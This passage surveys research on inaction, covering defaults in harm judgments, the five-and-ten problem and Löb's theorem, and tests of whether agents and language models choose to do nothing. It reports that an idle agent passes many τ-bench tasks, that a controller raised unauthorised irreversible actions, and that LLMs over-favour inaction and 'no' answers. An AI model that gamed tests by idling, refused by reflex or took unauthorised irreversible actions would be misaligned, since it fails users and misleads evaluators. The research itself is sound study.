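Whether an omission counts as harm also depends on the list of options. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob, the driver. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the fence injures him and 0 if his car hits the stationary car. The default utility is 1.

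In the manufacturer's model, the car can only steer into the fence or do nothing. Hitting the fence still counts as a cause of Bob's injury, because the definition of causation lets us hold fixed that his car never hit the other one. So the car harmed Bob. But Beckers and colleagues say that it did not *strictly* harm him, because he would have been even worse off if it had done nothing.

Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If he is right and the model includes a third option, "alert the driver", the car strictly harmed him. The manufacturer left that option out because its standard allows drivers ten seconds to react and the crash was eight seconds away. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle who is right. In their framework, the car's failure to alert Bob can count against it only if the modeller lists alerting him as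 an option.

### Where the default comes from

If the default action is the no-op, an omission can never harm anyone. A modeller who chooses this default has therefore assumed that omissions are harmless, even though the choice may look neutral. If the default is instead the best available action for the other person, every failure to benefit them counts as a harm, including Batman's failure to benefit Robin.

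Suppose a doctor doesn't give a drug that raises a patient's chance of survival from 0.4 to 0.9 and never kills anyone who would have lived without it. The expected harm depends on where we get the default:

| Source of the default | Default | Expected harm of not giving the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A guideline that requires the drug | the patient gets it | 0.5 |
| The doctor's habit of leaving such patients untreated | he does not | 0 |
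| Her absence, if a colleague would have treated him | he gets it | 0.5 |
| Her absence, if nobody else was on the ward | he does not | 0 |

A default based on norms fits the way people judge professionals. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing negligent medical decisions with a standard clinical policy. Such a default also explains why a promise to water the plants matters. But if we define harm by a norm, harm can no longer explain that norm. If the doctor ought to give the drug *because* withholding it would harm the patient, we can't define harm by what she ought to do. The definition would also count neglect as harmless whenever a bad guideline permitted it.

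We can observe habits, and people plan around what usually happens, as the waiter does with tips. But judging harm against habit excuses anyone who always behaves badly. By that standard, a doctor who has always neglected her patients would not harm another patient by neglecting him.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened in the agent's absence requires neither norms nor records of past behaviour. It gives the intuitive answer for the golf clubs, that Batman did not harm Robin, since Robin would have had none without him. But it gives the same answer when Robin is a caddy who relies on getting a set every season, which seems wrong. It also makes harm depend on who else was available, so a patient's only doctor could let him die without harming him.

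*A Simple Analysis of Harm* proposes a rival to the counterfactual and causal accounts, on which an event harms someone if it has a negative influence on her well-being. This may avoid the need for a default, but someone who thinks that the diner harms the waiter and that Batman does not harm Robin still has to explain why only the diner's omission has a negative influence.

Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing a default and expect reasonable people to disagree. In one of their examples, a hospital uses a program to read brain scans. The program is more accurate than doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares his death with what a doctor would have achieved. The hospital regards using the program as the best policy and compares his death only with what could have happened under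 that policy. The family and the hospital may agree on every fact about the case, so better data on tumours would not end the dispute. Developers of such a system can at least calculate the harm under both defaults before anyone uses it.

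## Modelling an agent that reasons about its own program

All the models so far treat the agent's choice as an input. The modeller writes a row for each option, fills in what would follow, and leaves whatever produces the choice out of the table. Treating the choice as an input is harder when the agent is a program inside the world it models, because its action then follows mathematically from its code, as 12 follows from 5 + 7. If the code returns "take the five-dollar bill", supposing that the program takes the ten-dollar bill contradicts a mathematical fact, which the program may be able to prove.

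*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, acting only through the controller and seeing only the screen, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, so her decision is itself a fact about that environment. Suppose she must choose between $5 and $10. If she is certain that she won't take the $10, she can't calculate the value of taking it by conditioning, because she would have to divide zero by zero. An agent that reasons by logical proof has a worse problem, because a false supposition implies every statement.

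### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Let $A$ be the output of the agent's program and $U$ the output of the universe's program, which simply pays out the bill that the agent takes. Each program can refer to the other's code. The agent's program has three lines:

1. For a limited time, search for a proof of a sentence of the form "if $A=5$ then $U=x$, and if $A=10$ then $U=y$".
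2. If the search finds such a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

If the search is long enough, it succeeds and the agent takes the five dollars, even though five is less than ten.

The reason is *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable". If a system can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then it can prove $P$:

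$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

According to the theorem, the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because one might expect a sensible system to accept that statement for every sentence.

Now let $P$ be the sentence "if $A=5$ then $U=5$, and if $A=10$ then $U=0$". In logic, an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The argument runs as follows:

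1. Suppose $P$ has a proof that the agent can find in time.
2. The agent finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, it returns 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent did not take the ten, so "if $A=10$ then $U=0$" is true as well, because its first part is false.
5. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent can work this out from the two programs, which means that it can prove $\Box P\to P$.
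6. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The proof is valid and the sentence it proves is true, but the agent is wrong to use that sentence as a guide to what it would have got by taking the ten. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent needs a long search to find the spurious proof.

The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* questions the use of Löb's theorem here, particularly the step where a proof of $P$ makes $P$ true because the agent acts on it. The step is valid for this program, because its second line makes it act on such a proof. But a reply to the post points out that proving $A=5$ is not the same as taking the five, and that a program could be written to do the opposite of what it proves.

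### Defying the proof

Under the *chicken rule*, before the agent compares its options, it looks for proofs that it won't take particular actions. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action at once.

A short proof from the universe's program shows that if $A=10$ then $U=10$. A spurious proof would show that if $A=10$ then $U=0$. Since $U$ can't be both, combining the two gives a slightly longer proof that $A$ is not 10. If the agent searches far enough to find that longer proof, it takes the ten, and its proof system has proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, an agent that searches this far has no spurious proof to find.

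*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds a reason for the rule. An agent that acts in accordance with proofs about its own behaviour can be manipulated, because an adversary can use Löb's theorem to construct a proof that the agent will take whatever action the adversary wants.

The chicken rule requires an agent to take any action it proves it will not take. An agent with a reliable proof system never has to do this, but the rule is dangerous for an agent with an unreliable one. A self-driving car that wrongly proved "I will not drive off this bridge" would have to drive off it.

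Another repair is to search through proofs in order of length and act on the first one that gives a value for both bills. This agent takes the ten, because it is very easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. However, spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. If the universe's program pays the same amounts but reaches them by a long, obscure calculation, the shortest proof is a spurious one that skips the calculation.

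If an agent is never certain what it will do, it avoids the division by zero, but it can still misjudge an action it rarely takes. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a robot that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, but a robot with damaged circuits ends up with −100. Given that it goes right, the robot is almost certainly damaged, so the right path has an expected utility of −100 and the robot keeps left. It therefore never finds out what the right path is worth to an undamaged robot.

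A better remedy is to make the agent take each action occasionally, at times it can't predict, so that its estimates come from experience. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes this *epsilon exploration* as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that reason with probabilities. It works in many cases, but it measures what happens when the agent acts *unpredictably*. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not predict a random theft, so exploration makes stealing look profitable, even though an applicant whose policy was to steal would never get the job.

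*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Löb's theorem depends on self-referential sentences and three assumptions about belief: the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs by a simple "if–then" step, it believes that it has the beliefs it has, and it believes every theorem. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief include these assumptions, and the paper shows that those logics become inconsistent when self-referential sentences are allowed. It proposes two replacement logics that avoid the theorem. An agent that can't derive Löb's theorem is safe from this particular argument, but it still needs a way to work out how much it would have received by taking the ten.

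### The action that a failed search returns

The third line of the agent's program, "otherwise, return 10", is a default action. If the default is to stay put, it is also a null action, but of a different kind from the five in the doctor's table. The program returns it when a search for proofs finds nothing in time, without comparing it with anything. In this respect it resembles the default policy that steers a car while a slow network is still computing.

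The agent's choice depends on which action is the default. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent takes the five only because taking the five was tied to finding a proof and taking the ten was the default. If we swap them, the agent looks for a proof that the ten pays more, finds the genuine one and takes the ten.

| Action if the proof turns up | Default | Result of a very short search | Result of a very long search |
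|---|---|---|---|
| take 5 | take 10 | 10 | 5 |
| take 10 | take 5 | 5 | 10 |

In the first row, the agent earns more the less it thinks. In both rows, a long enough search leads away from the default.

This undermines the seemingly cautious design of a machine that does nothing unless it can prove that acting is better. Suppose pressing a button gives −100 and doing nothing gives 0. Let $P$ be "if I press, I get −100, and if I do nothing, I get −200". If $P$ is provable, the machine presses the button and gets −100, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is also true, because its condition, that the machine does nothing, is false. By Löb's theorem $P$ is provable, so with a long enough search the machine presses the button. Making inaction the default protects the machine only while its search is short, unless it also has something like the chicken rule.

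The same theorem can have good results when agents interact. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players cooperates or defects. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that can read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. If two FairBots could prove that both will cooperate, both would cooperate. By Löb's theorem, they can therefore prove it, so both cooperate.

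By the same argument, two programs will defect against each other if each cooperates by default and defects only if it can prove that the other will defect.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. The paper constructs a second program, PrudentBot, that defects in this case.

### Intervening on the decision function

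*Functional decision theory* approaches the problem without searching for proofs. The agent asks what would follow if its decision function, the mathematical rule that its program computes, had a different output. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) includes a variable for that output in the agent's model of the world and intervenes on it. If $P$ now stands for the agent's probabilities, $G$ for a graph of what depends on what, $x$ for its observations and $V$ for the value of the outcome, the agent chooses

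$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\left[V\mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)\right]$$

In the five-and-ten problem, setting the output to 10 makes the payment 10, and setting it to 5 makes the payment 5, so the agent takes the ten. Setting the output creates no contradiction because the intervention cuts the link between the code and its output, just as $do(T=t)$ cut the link between the doctors' habits and the treatment.

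The best argument for functional decision theory comes from a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. An agent using causal decision theory treats the other copy's choice as fixed. If it gives that copy a probability $q$ of cooperating, its expected payoff is $3q$ from cooperating and $1+4q$ from defecting, so both copies defect and get 1 each. But two copies with the same input must give the same output, just as two working calculators must give the same answer to 5 + 7, so one can't defect while the other cooperates. An agent using functional decision theory treats both outputs as changing together. It compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

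Evidential decision theory also cooperates here, but it gives up petting the kitten because petting it would be evidence of having a parasite. Functional decision theory can avoid that mistake, since the parasite was there before the choice and does not compute the agent's decision function. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the theories as different ways of building a hypothetical world for each action. Evidential decision theory's hypothetical worlds differ greatly from the real one, causal decision theory's differ minimally, and functional decision theory's are somewhere in between.

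The main objection is that there is no agreed definition of an intervention on a mathematical fact. We can find out what a drug does by giving it to half of the patients, but we can't run an experiment in which a function has a different output for the same input. Suppose the other player's program differs from the agent's by one line, or computes the same function by another method. Whether its output should change when the agent supposes a different output for itself depends on the graph $G$, and the 2017 paper says that working out such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

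*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the same objection and narrows where it applies. It treats functional decision theory as causal decision theory with two changes: the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an action, and it uses logical instead of physical causation. Newcomb's problem needs only the first change, because the agent's decision rule physically influences the predictor. An agent that picks the best rule therefore takes one box without any logical causation. The case of the two copies needs the second change, because neither copy's choice physically affects the other's. The theory's answer to Newcomb's problem is therefore better supported than its answer for the copies.

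### Cartesian frames

How to divide the world into an agent and everything else is a modelling choice. Demski and Garrabrant point out that when we describe the five-and-ten problem from outside, we have already separated the agent from its environment, so we can substitute different programs for the agent. Most of the modelling consists of making this division, which an agent inside the problem can't observe.

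*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) makes the division between agent and environment explicit. It defines a Cartesian frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds as a triple $(A,E,\cdot)$, where $A$ is the set of the agent's options, $E$ is the set of the environment's options, and $a\cdot e$ is the world that results from $a$ and $e$. A frame can be written as a matrix, much like Savage's table. The same world can have many frames, one for each way of dividing it up. For example, the agent can be a whole team in one frame and a single player in another, with her teammates as part of the environment.

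In Garrabrant's first example, a person either carries an umbrella or doesn't, without knowing the weather:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | $ur$ | $us$ |
| No umbrella | $nr$ | $ns$ |

Let $S$ be any set of worlds, such as $\{ur,us\}$, the worlds in which she has an umbrella. We can read three things off the rows:

- She can *ensure* $S$ if some row lies entirely inside $S$.
- She can *prevent* $S$ if some row lies entirely outside $S$.
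- She *controls* $S$ if she can do both.

She controls whether she has an umbrella, but she can't ensure $\{ur,ns\}$, the set of worlds in which she has an umbrella exactly when she needs one. Each row has one world in this set and one outside it.

The definition of observing is less familiar. An agent observes $S$ if it can make its choice depend on $S$. For any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it must have an option that has the same result as $a_0$ in every column where that result is in $S$, and the same result as $a_1$ in every other column. The person above can't observe rain, because the matrix has no row for "take the umbrella if it rains, otherwise leave it". Suppose she looks out of the window first. The matrix then gets two more rows:

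| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella if it rains | $ur$ | $ns$ |
| Umbrella if it is sunny | $nr$ | $us$ |

Now she observes whether it rains, and she also controls whether her umbrella matches the weather.

Someone who owns no umbrella has only the row $(nr, ns)$. She controls nothing, since her single row can't be both inside and outside the same set. But according to the definition she observes everything, because her only pair of options is the same row twice, and that row counts as "do this if it rains and do this if it doesn't". An agent that can only do nothing therefore observes everything and controls nothing, even if it has no sensors. The definition is a useful check of what a machine can sense only if the machine has at least two options with different results.

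An agent can also lack control because it may be absent. Garrabrant adds a third column to the four-row matrix for the case where a meteor strikes before the person is born. The world in that column is the same in every row, so she can no longer ensure that there is an umbrella, and therefore doesn't control whether there is one. She can still ensure that she has an umbrella if there is no meteor.

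If the environment has at least one option, no agent can both control and observe the same set of worlds $S$. Suppose that in some column $e$, option $a_1$ leads to a world in $S$ and option $a_0$ leads to a world outside it. If the agent could observe $S$, it would have an option $a$ that copies $a_0$ when the result of $a$ is in $S$ and copies $a_1$ when it isn't. If $a\cdot e$ is in $S$, it must equal $a_0\cdot e$, which is outside $S$. If $a\cdot e$ is outside $S$, it must equal $a_1\cdot e$, which is in $S$. Both cases are contradictions, so an agent can observe $S$ only if, in every column, its choice makes no difference to whether the resulting world is in $S$.

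This rules out the reasoning that misled the proof-based agent. As a frame, the five-and-ten problem has two rows and one column, with 5 in one cell and 10 in the other. The agent controls which bill it gets, so it can't treat its choice as an observation. But the frame starts from the assumption that the agent can choose freely, and it includes no method for a program to find the two rows by reading its own code.

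*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), like Savage's work, treats two rows as the same act if they agree in every column. In one example, an agent gets chocolate if it asks for some and there is any, and otherwise gets a piece of fruit. If the cupboard never contained chocolate, asking and not asking would be one act. Whether doing nothing is a separate option therefore depends on what else could happen and on how much detail the worlds include. If they recorded whether the agent had spoken, the two rows would differ even if there were never any chocolate.

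They also represent a commitment by deleting rows. Suppose a driver values the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 in cloud and 7 in sun, and values the highway at 5 and a country road at 6 in any weather. If she rules out the country road, the frame loses that row and keeps all its columns. An agent that commits to doing nothing keeps a single row, which has the odd consequence for observation described above. The framework does not yet include probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues list as future work, so it can't by itself determine which row is best.

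### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) models the agent as part of the world. The agent assigns probabilities to whole *universes*, each of which includes the agent's own behaviour as well as its surroundings. It predicts its next action along with its next observation, and learns about itself the same way it learns about everything else.

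An agent's own action can therefore be evidence about other agents. Suppose an agent in a prisoner's dilemma assigns probability $s$ to the other player being a copy of it, which will make the same choice. If the other player is not a copy, the agent expects it to cooperate half of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperating has an expected payoff of $1.5+1.5s$ and defecting has one of $3-2s$, so the agent should cooperate if $s$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. To work this out, the agent doesn't need access to the other player's code or a theory of interventions on mathematical facts.

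This is evidential reasoning, and Meulemans and colleagues defend it as rational for agents that are part of their world. Two systems built from the same base model are really connected, unlike the hospital program's orders and the infection, and they tend to act alike. Causal decision theorists would still object that cooperating doesn't make the other player cooperate.

To learn how similar the other players are, the agent must initially assign some probability to the true universe. This condition, called a *grain of truth*, is hard to meet when agents model each other. Suppose we add agent 1's policy to the possibilities that agent 2 considers. Agent 2's best policy may then change to one that agent 1 has not considered. Adding that policy to agent 1's list may change agent 1's policy, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prediction method exists that avoids this problem, because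 an agent using it can reason consistently about universes whose agents use the same method. The method builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable environment but is not part of any of them. Like AIXI, it is a theoretical ideal that no one could run as a program.

The method gives simpler universes a higher probability. A universe in which several agents run similar programs takes less code to describe, so the agent starts out expecting others to resemble it. In the example, this raises $s$ before the agent has any evidence about the other player, which helps if that player is a copy of the agent but is risky if it is a stranger.

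Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents have a grain of truth, their behaviour approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response, or very nearly so, to its own beliefs about the universe and itself. This doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the best response depends on those beliefs. The convergence theorem behind the result covers only predictions of what happens under the policy the agent actually follows, so an agent that always took the five could predict its own future perfectly and still be wrong about what it would get for taking the ten.

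## Testing whether an agent can choose to do nothing

An agent may never choose the no-op, or may never choose anything else, even if its model describes the no-op correctly. An easy check is to run a second agent that sends no command at any step. The developer can compare this agent's score, which is the value of inaction in the test, with the value of always waiting in the model. If that value is 0 in the model of the leaking roof but the do-nothing agent loses 2 a week, the model has the wrong reward for the no-op.

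### An agent that returns nothing

The same check can expose a fault in the test. τ-bench is a set of simulated customer-service tasks for language-model agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

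*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that an agent passes a τ-bench task if and only if the database ends up as the task expects. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket. An agent that looks up the rule and refuses leaves the database unchanged, and so does an agent that never reads the request. Both pass, although only the first chose not to act.

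The impossible tasks are worth keeping, because a test without them can't detect an agent that grants every request. But they make a single percentage hard to interpret. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 language models on 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% (27 tasks), and GPT-5 at its medium setting passed 30% (15 tasks). If an idle agent would pass 38% of these tasks too (19 tasks), Claude Opus 4.1 could have passed anywhere from 8 to 27 of the 31 tasks that call for a change, a success rate of 26% to 87%. On the same assumption, GPT-5 must have failed at least 4 of the 19 tasks that an idle agent would pass, presumably by changing a booking that it should have left alone.

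Zhu and colleagues recommend making the expected end state too complex for a trivial change to produce. That doesn't help with an impossible task, whose correct end state is the starting state. A tester could instead report separate success rates for tasks that need a change and tasks that need none. A tester could also pair each impossible request with a possible one, such as changing a refundable ticket, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing would then score 0, as would an agent that grants every request.

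### Idle controllers for a power grid

In the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, programs control a simulated electricity grid. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first competition, in which programs operated a grid with 20 power lines and 5 generators over several days in five-minute steps. The organisers used a do-nothing agent as the simplest baseline and set the limit on computing time at ten times that agent's running time. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that the organisers moved to a larger grid for 2020, with 59 lines and 22 generators.

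Sending no command leaves the grid's connections as they are, but the load on each line still changes with electricity use. While every line stays well below its limit, inaction is a reasonable choice, and a careless command could make things worse. The do-nothing agent is therefore a baseline that a program has to beat. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this agent has a competition score of 0, so a positive score means that a program did better than inaction. τ-bench scores aren't measured relative to inaction, so a reader who sees 30% can't tell that an idle agent would have done better.

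Beating the idle agent is only a minimum. The survey also describes a *greedy agent*, which simulates the next step for each action and picks the action with the best reward or the lowest maximum line load. This agent gives good results, and according to the survey, a learning program that comes close to it is usually quite good.

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) uses 1,004 test scenarios, each with 8,064 steps, or 28 days at five minutes a step. A total score over so many steps doesn't show which commands contributed to it, or whether the program could have left most of them out.

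### Replacing choices with a default action

*Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) proposes a way to find which of an agent's choices mattered. It adapts a debugging technique that compares the code run in failing software tests with the code run in successful ones. The tester picks a set of states and runs the agent, replacing its choice with a default action whenever it reaches one of them. After many runs with different sets, the tester ranks the states by how much the replacement affected success. If the default action is a very good option in a state, the agent's own decision there counts as unimportant.

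The car heading for a stopped lorry shows why it helps to replace several choices at once. Suppose the car is at distance 6 and speed 2, and the agent brakes whenever the car is moving. The default is to give no command, so the car coasts and loses 1 unit of speed with probability 0.2.

| States in which the car coasts | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| distance 6, speed 2 | 0% |
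| distance 4, speed 2 | 0% |
| both | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% |

A tester who replaced only one choice at a time would conclude that neither mattered, because the agent can still brake in the other state. If the tester instead replaces each choice in half of the runs, independently of the other, the collision rate is 32% in runs that replace the choice at distance 6 and 0% in the rest. The rates are the same for the choice at distance 4.

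The ranking of decisions depends on the default. If a car brakes automatically when it gets no command, every choice to brake ranks as unimportant. *Ranking Policy Decisions* suggests "proceed in the same direction" as an obvious default for navigation, and allows the default to be a whole policy. When there is no obvious default, the fallback is a random action.

This test can detect an agent that acts too much when the default action is a no-op. If the agent sends a command at nearly every step, but replacing most of those commands with no-ops leaves its success rate unchanged, it did not need the replaced commands. The lazy gap measures something similar, the value of taking control at one step, but calculating it requires action values. The replacement test requires only runs of the finished agent.

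### Acting when no action is called for

The controller in *Agents' Last Doubt* needed a way to do nothing, because it lowered a language model's score by intervening too often. To train it, the researchers saved 1,036 decision points from tasks in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents use software tools. They copied the environment at each point and forced a different kind of action in each copy: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. After that turn, the agent continued as usual.

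This produced 3,115 outcomes, from which the controller learned to predict success, the cost of the interaction and the risk of an unauthorised irreversible action. Its predictions estimate the action value $Q^{\pi}$, which assumes that the agent follows its usual policy $\pi$ after the action. If the controller overrides the agent again on the next turn, that assumption is false and the estimate no longer applies.

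The controller also has no estimate for leaving the agent alone, because that is not one of the four actions. It can step back only through a stopping rule, which returns control to the agent for the rest of the task when the controller proposes the same kind of action three times in a row. The researchers varied that number on 89 families of tasks that they had kept out of training:

| Identical proposals before the controller stops | Decision points it overrides | Change in overall score |
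|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | +0.036 |
| 3 | 20% | +0.023 |
| 4 | 32% | +0.004 |
| 5 | 42% | −0.007 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from no effect.

The evidence for the controller itself is weaker than the evidence against constant intervention. The agents were fairly small Qwen3 language models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All three improved on average on the new tasks, but the two smaller models' confidence intervals include zero when they allow for differences between task families. Unauthorised irreversible actions also became more common under the controller with its stopping rule, in every evaluation that reported them. The training data were noisy too. When the researchers repeated the labelling three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

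*Agents' Last Doubt* also cites two 2025 benchmarks in which the agent should sometimes make no tool call. When2Call, by Hayley Ross and colleagues, tests whether a model correctly chooses to call a tool, ask for clarification, answer directly or admit that it can't answer. The last three involve no tool call, so a model that never called a tool would still have to choose among them. FAIL-TALMS, by Eduardo Treviño and colleagues, includes ambiguous requests and unavailable tools. Neither benchmark is mainly a test of waiting. Testing that requires a world that changes by itself, such as the simulated kitchen where the soup takes 18 steps to cook.

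### Preferring inaction in moral dilemmas

An agent can also do nothing too often. People show *omission bias* when they judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from inaction.

Standard dilemmas are a poor test of whether an agent can choose to do nothing. In the trolley problem, someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from a larger group of people towards one person. As *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* points out, saving more people in such cases requires acting, so the answer depends on both a moral view and a willingness to act. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the results of asking two OpenAI models for advice on this problem 1,000 times each. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. The experiment can't show whether o1-mini gives more weight to the number of lives or is more willing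 to recommend action.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how language models and people responded to moral dilemmas. The first study used a representative US sample of 285 people. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, replicated the result, the second using everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

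404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required no action.

Most of the models also tended to answer "no" regardless of what that answer meant. For the Reddit dilemmas, 404 Media reports a difference between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

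Cheung and colleagues trace both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases. Dolan reports that the version without this training did not, and neither did a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence about Llama 3.1, but the comparison covers only one model family.

### Whether newer models show the bias

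Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested 13 models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can kill it to end its pain. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver tells him to, and the model is asked, "Will you have him do it?" In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver intervenes, and the model is asked, "Will you stop him?" A model that answers "no" to both questions has chosen inaction twice, although the deer lives on in pain in the first version and dies in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and two "yes" answers as *action bias*. One "yes" and one "no" show a consistent preference about whether the deer should die.

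| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

All 13 models showed some omission bias, but Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o had more action bias. Lee and colleagues compared two model sizes in each of three families, and the larger model had less omission bias every time.

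The percentages describe unusually hard cases. Lee and colleagues kept dilemmas on which a language model gave conflicting answers when arguing from different ethical theories. Eight of the models chose inaction in both versions of these dilemmas 30% of the time, compared with 17% for a random sample from the full pool. No people took the test, so it can't show whether the models are more biased than people. The test also can't show a trend since 2025, because GPT-4o, which Cheung and colleagues also tested, has the lowest rate of all 13 models.

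The test has a more serious flaw. "No" means inaction in both versions, so a model that simply tends to say "no" looks the same as one that avoids acting. Two more questions would separate them:

| | The friend waits for the driver's word | The friend will act unless the driver stops him |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" means acting | Will you have him do it? | Will you stop him? |
| "Yes" means inaction | Will you stay silent? | Will you let him do it? |

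A model that always chooses inaction answers "no" to both questions in the upper row and "yes" to both in the lower row. A model that is biased toward the word "no" answers "no" to all four questions.

The flaw probably matters for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) asked ten models whether they approved or opposed a course of action, and varied the wording, the order of the answers and the labels. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the answer listed last. Once Huang balanced out both effects, the model had no clear tendency to reject what the question proposed. Some of its 17.9% on the deer test may therefore reflect a preference for the word "no".

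Huang's panel includes newer models, such as Claude Opus 5, for which all of these effects were small at maximum reasoning. But the experiment measures reactions to the form of a question, not omission bias, so we still don't know whether the newest models prefer inaction. A better test could avoid "yes" and "no" by having models state their decision in free text, which a separate model then classifies. Huang used this method, and classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored.

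Choosing inaction twice isn't always a mistake, since someone may believe on principle that they shouldn't interfere. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that action or inaction is morally better. But if the models held such a principle firmly, longer reasoning shouldn't change their answers much. Asking eight models to reason step by step before answering cut the average rate of double inaction from 30% to 14%. It also raised the rate of double action from 6% to 14%, so some of the change was an overcorrection. Asking the models to imagine the situation with the default reversed raised double inaction to 57%.

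A tester should also separate omission bias from *status quo bias*, a preference for keeping things as they are. *CogBias* (2026) makes this distinction. The two biases predict different choices when keeping things the same requires action. For example, if an insurance policy lapses unless the customer renews it, status quo bias favours renewing it, while omission bias favours letting it lapse.

### Tracing a symptom to its cause

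| Symptom | Likely fault in the model or the agent | Likely fault in the test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is always idle. | The no-op has a reward of 0 while damage continues, or the penalty for acting is too high. | An idle agent passes many of the tasks. |
| The agent is never idle. | The action set has no no-op, or the agent has no estimate of what leaving things alone is worth. | Every task calls for an action, so acting needlessly costs nothing. |
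| The agent acts constantly, but replacing its actions with no-ops changes nothing. | The model omits the cost of acting. | The default already solves the task, as automatic braking does. |
| The agent's answer changes when the tester rewords inaction. | The agent responds to a word, to the order of the answers or to whatever happens by default. | "No" always means inaction, or the two wordings describe different outcomes. |
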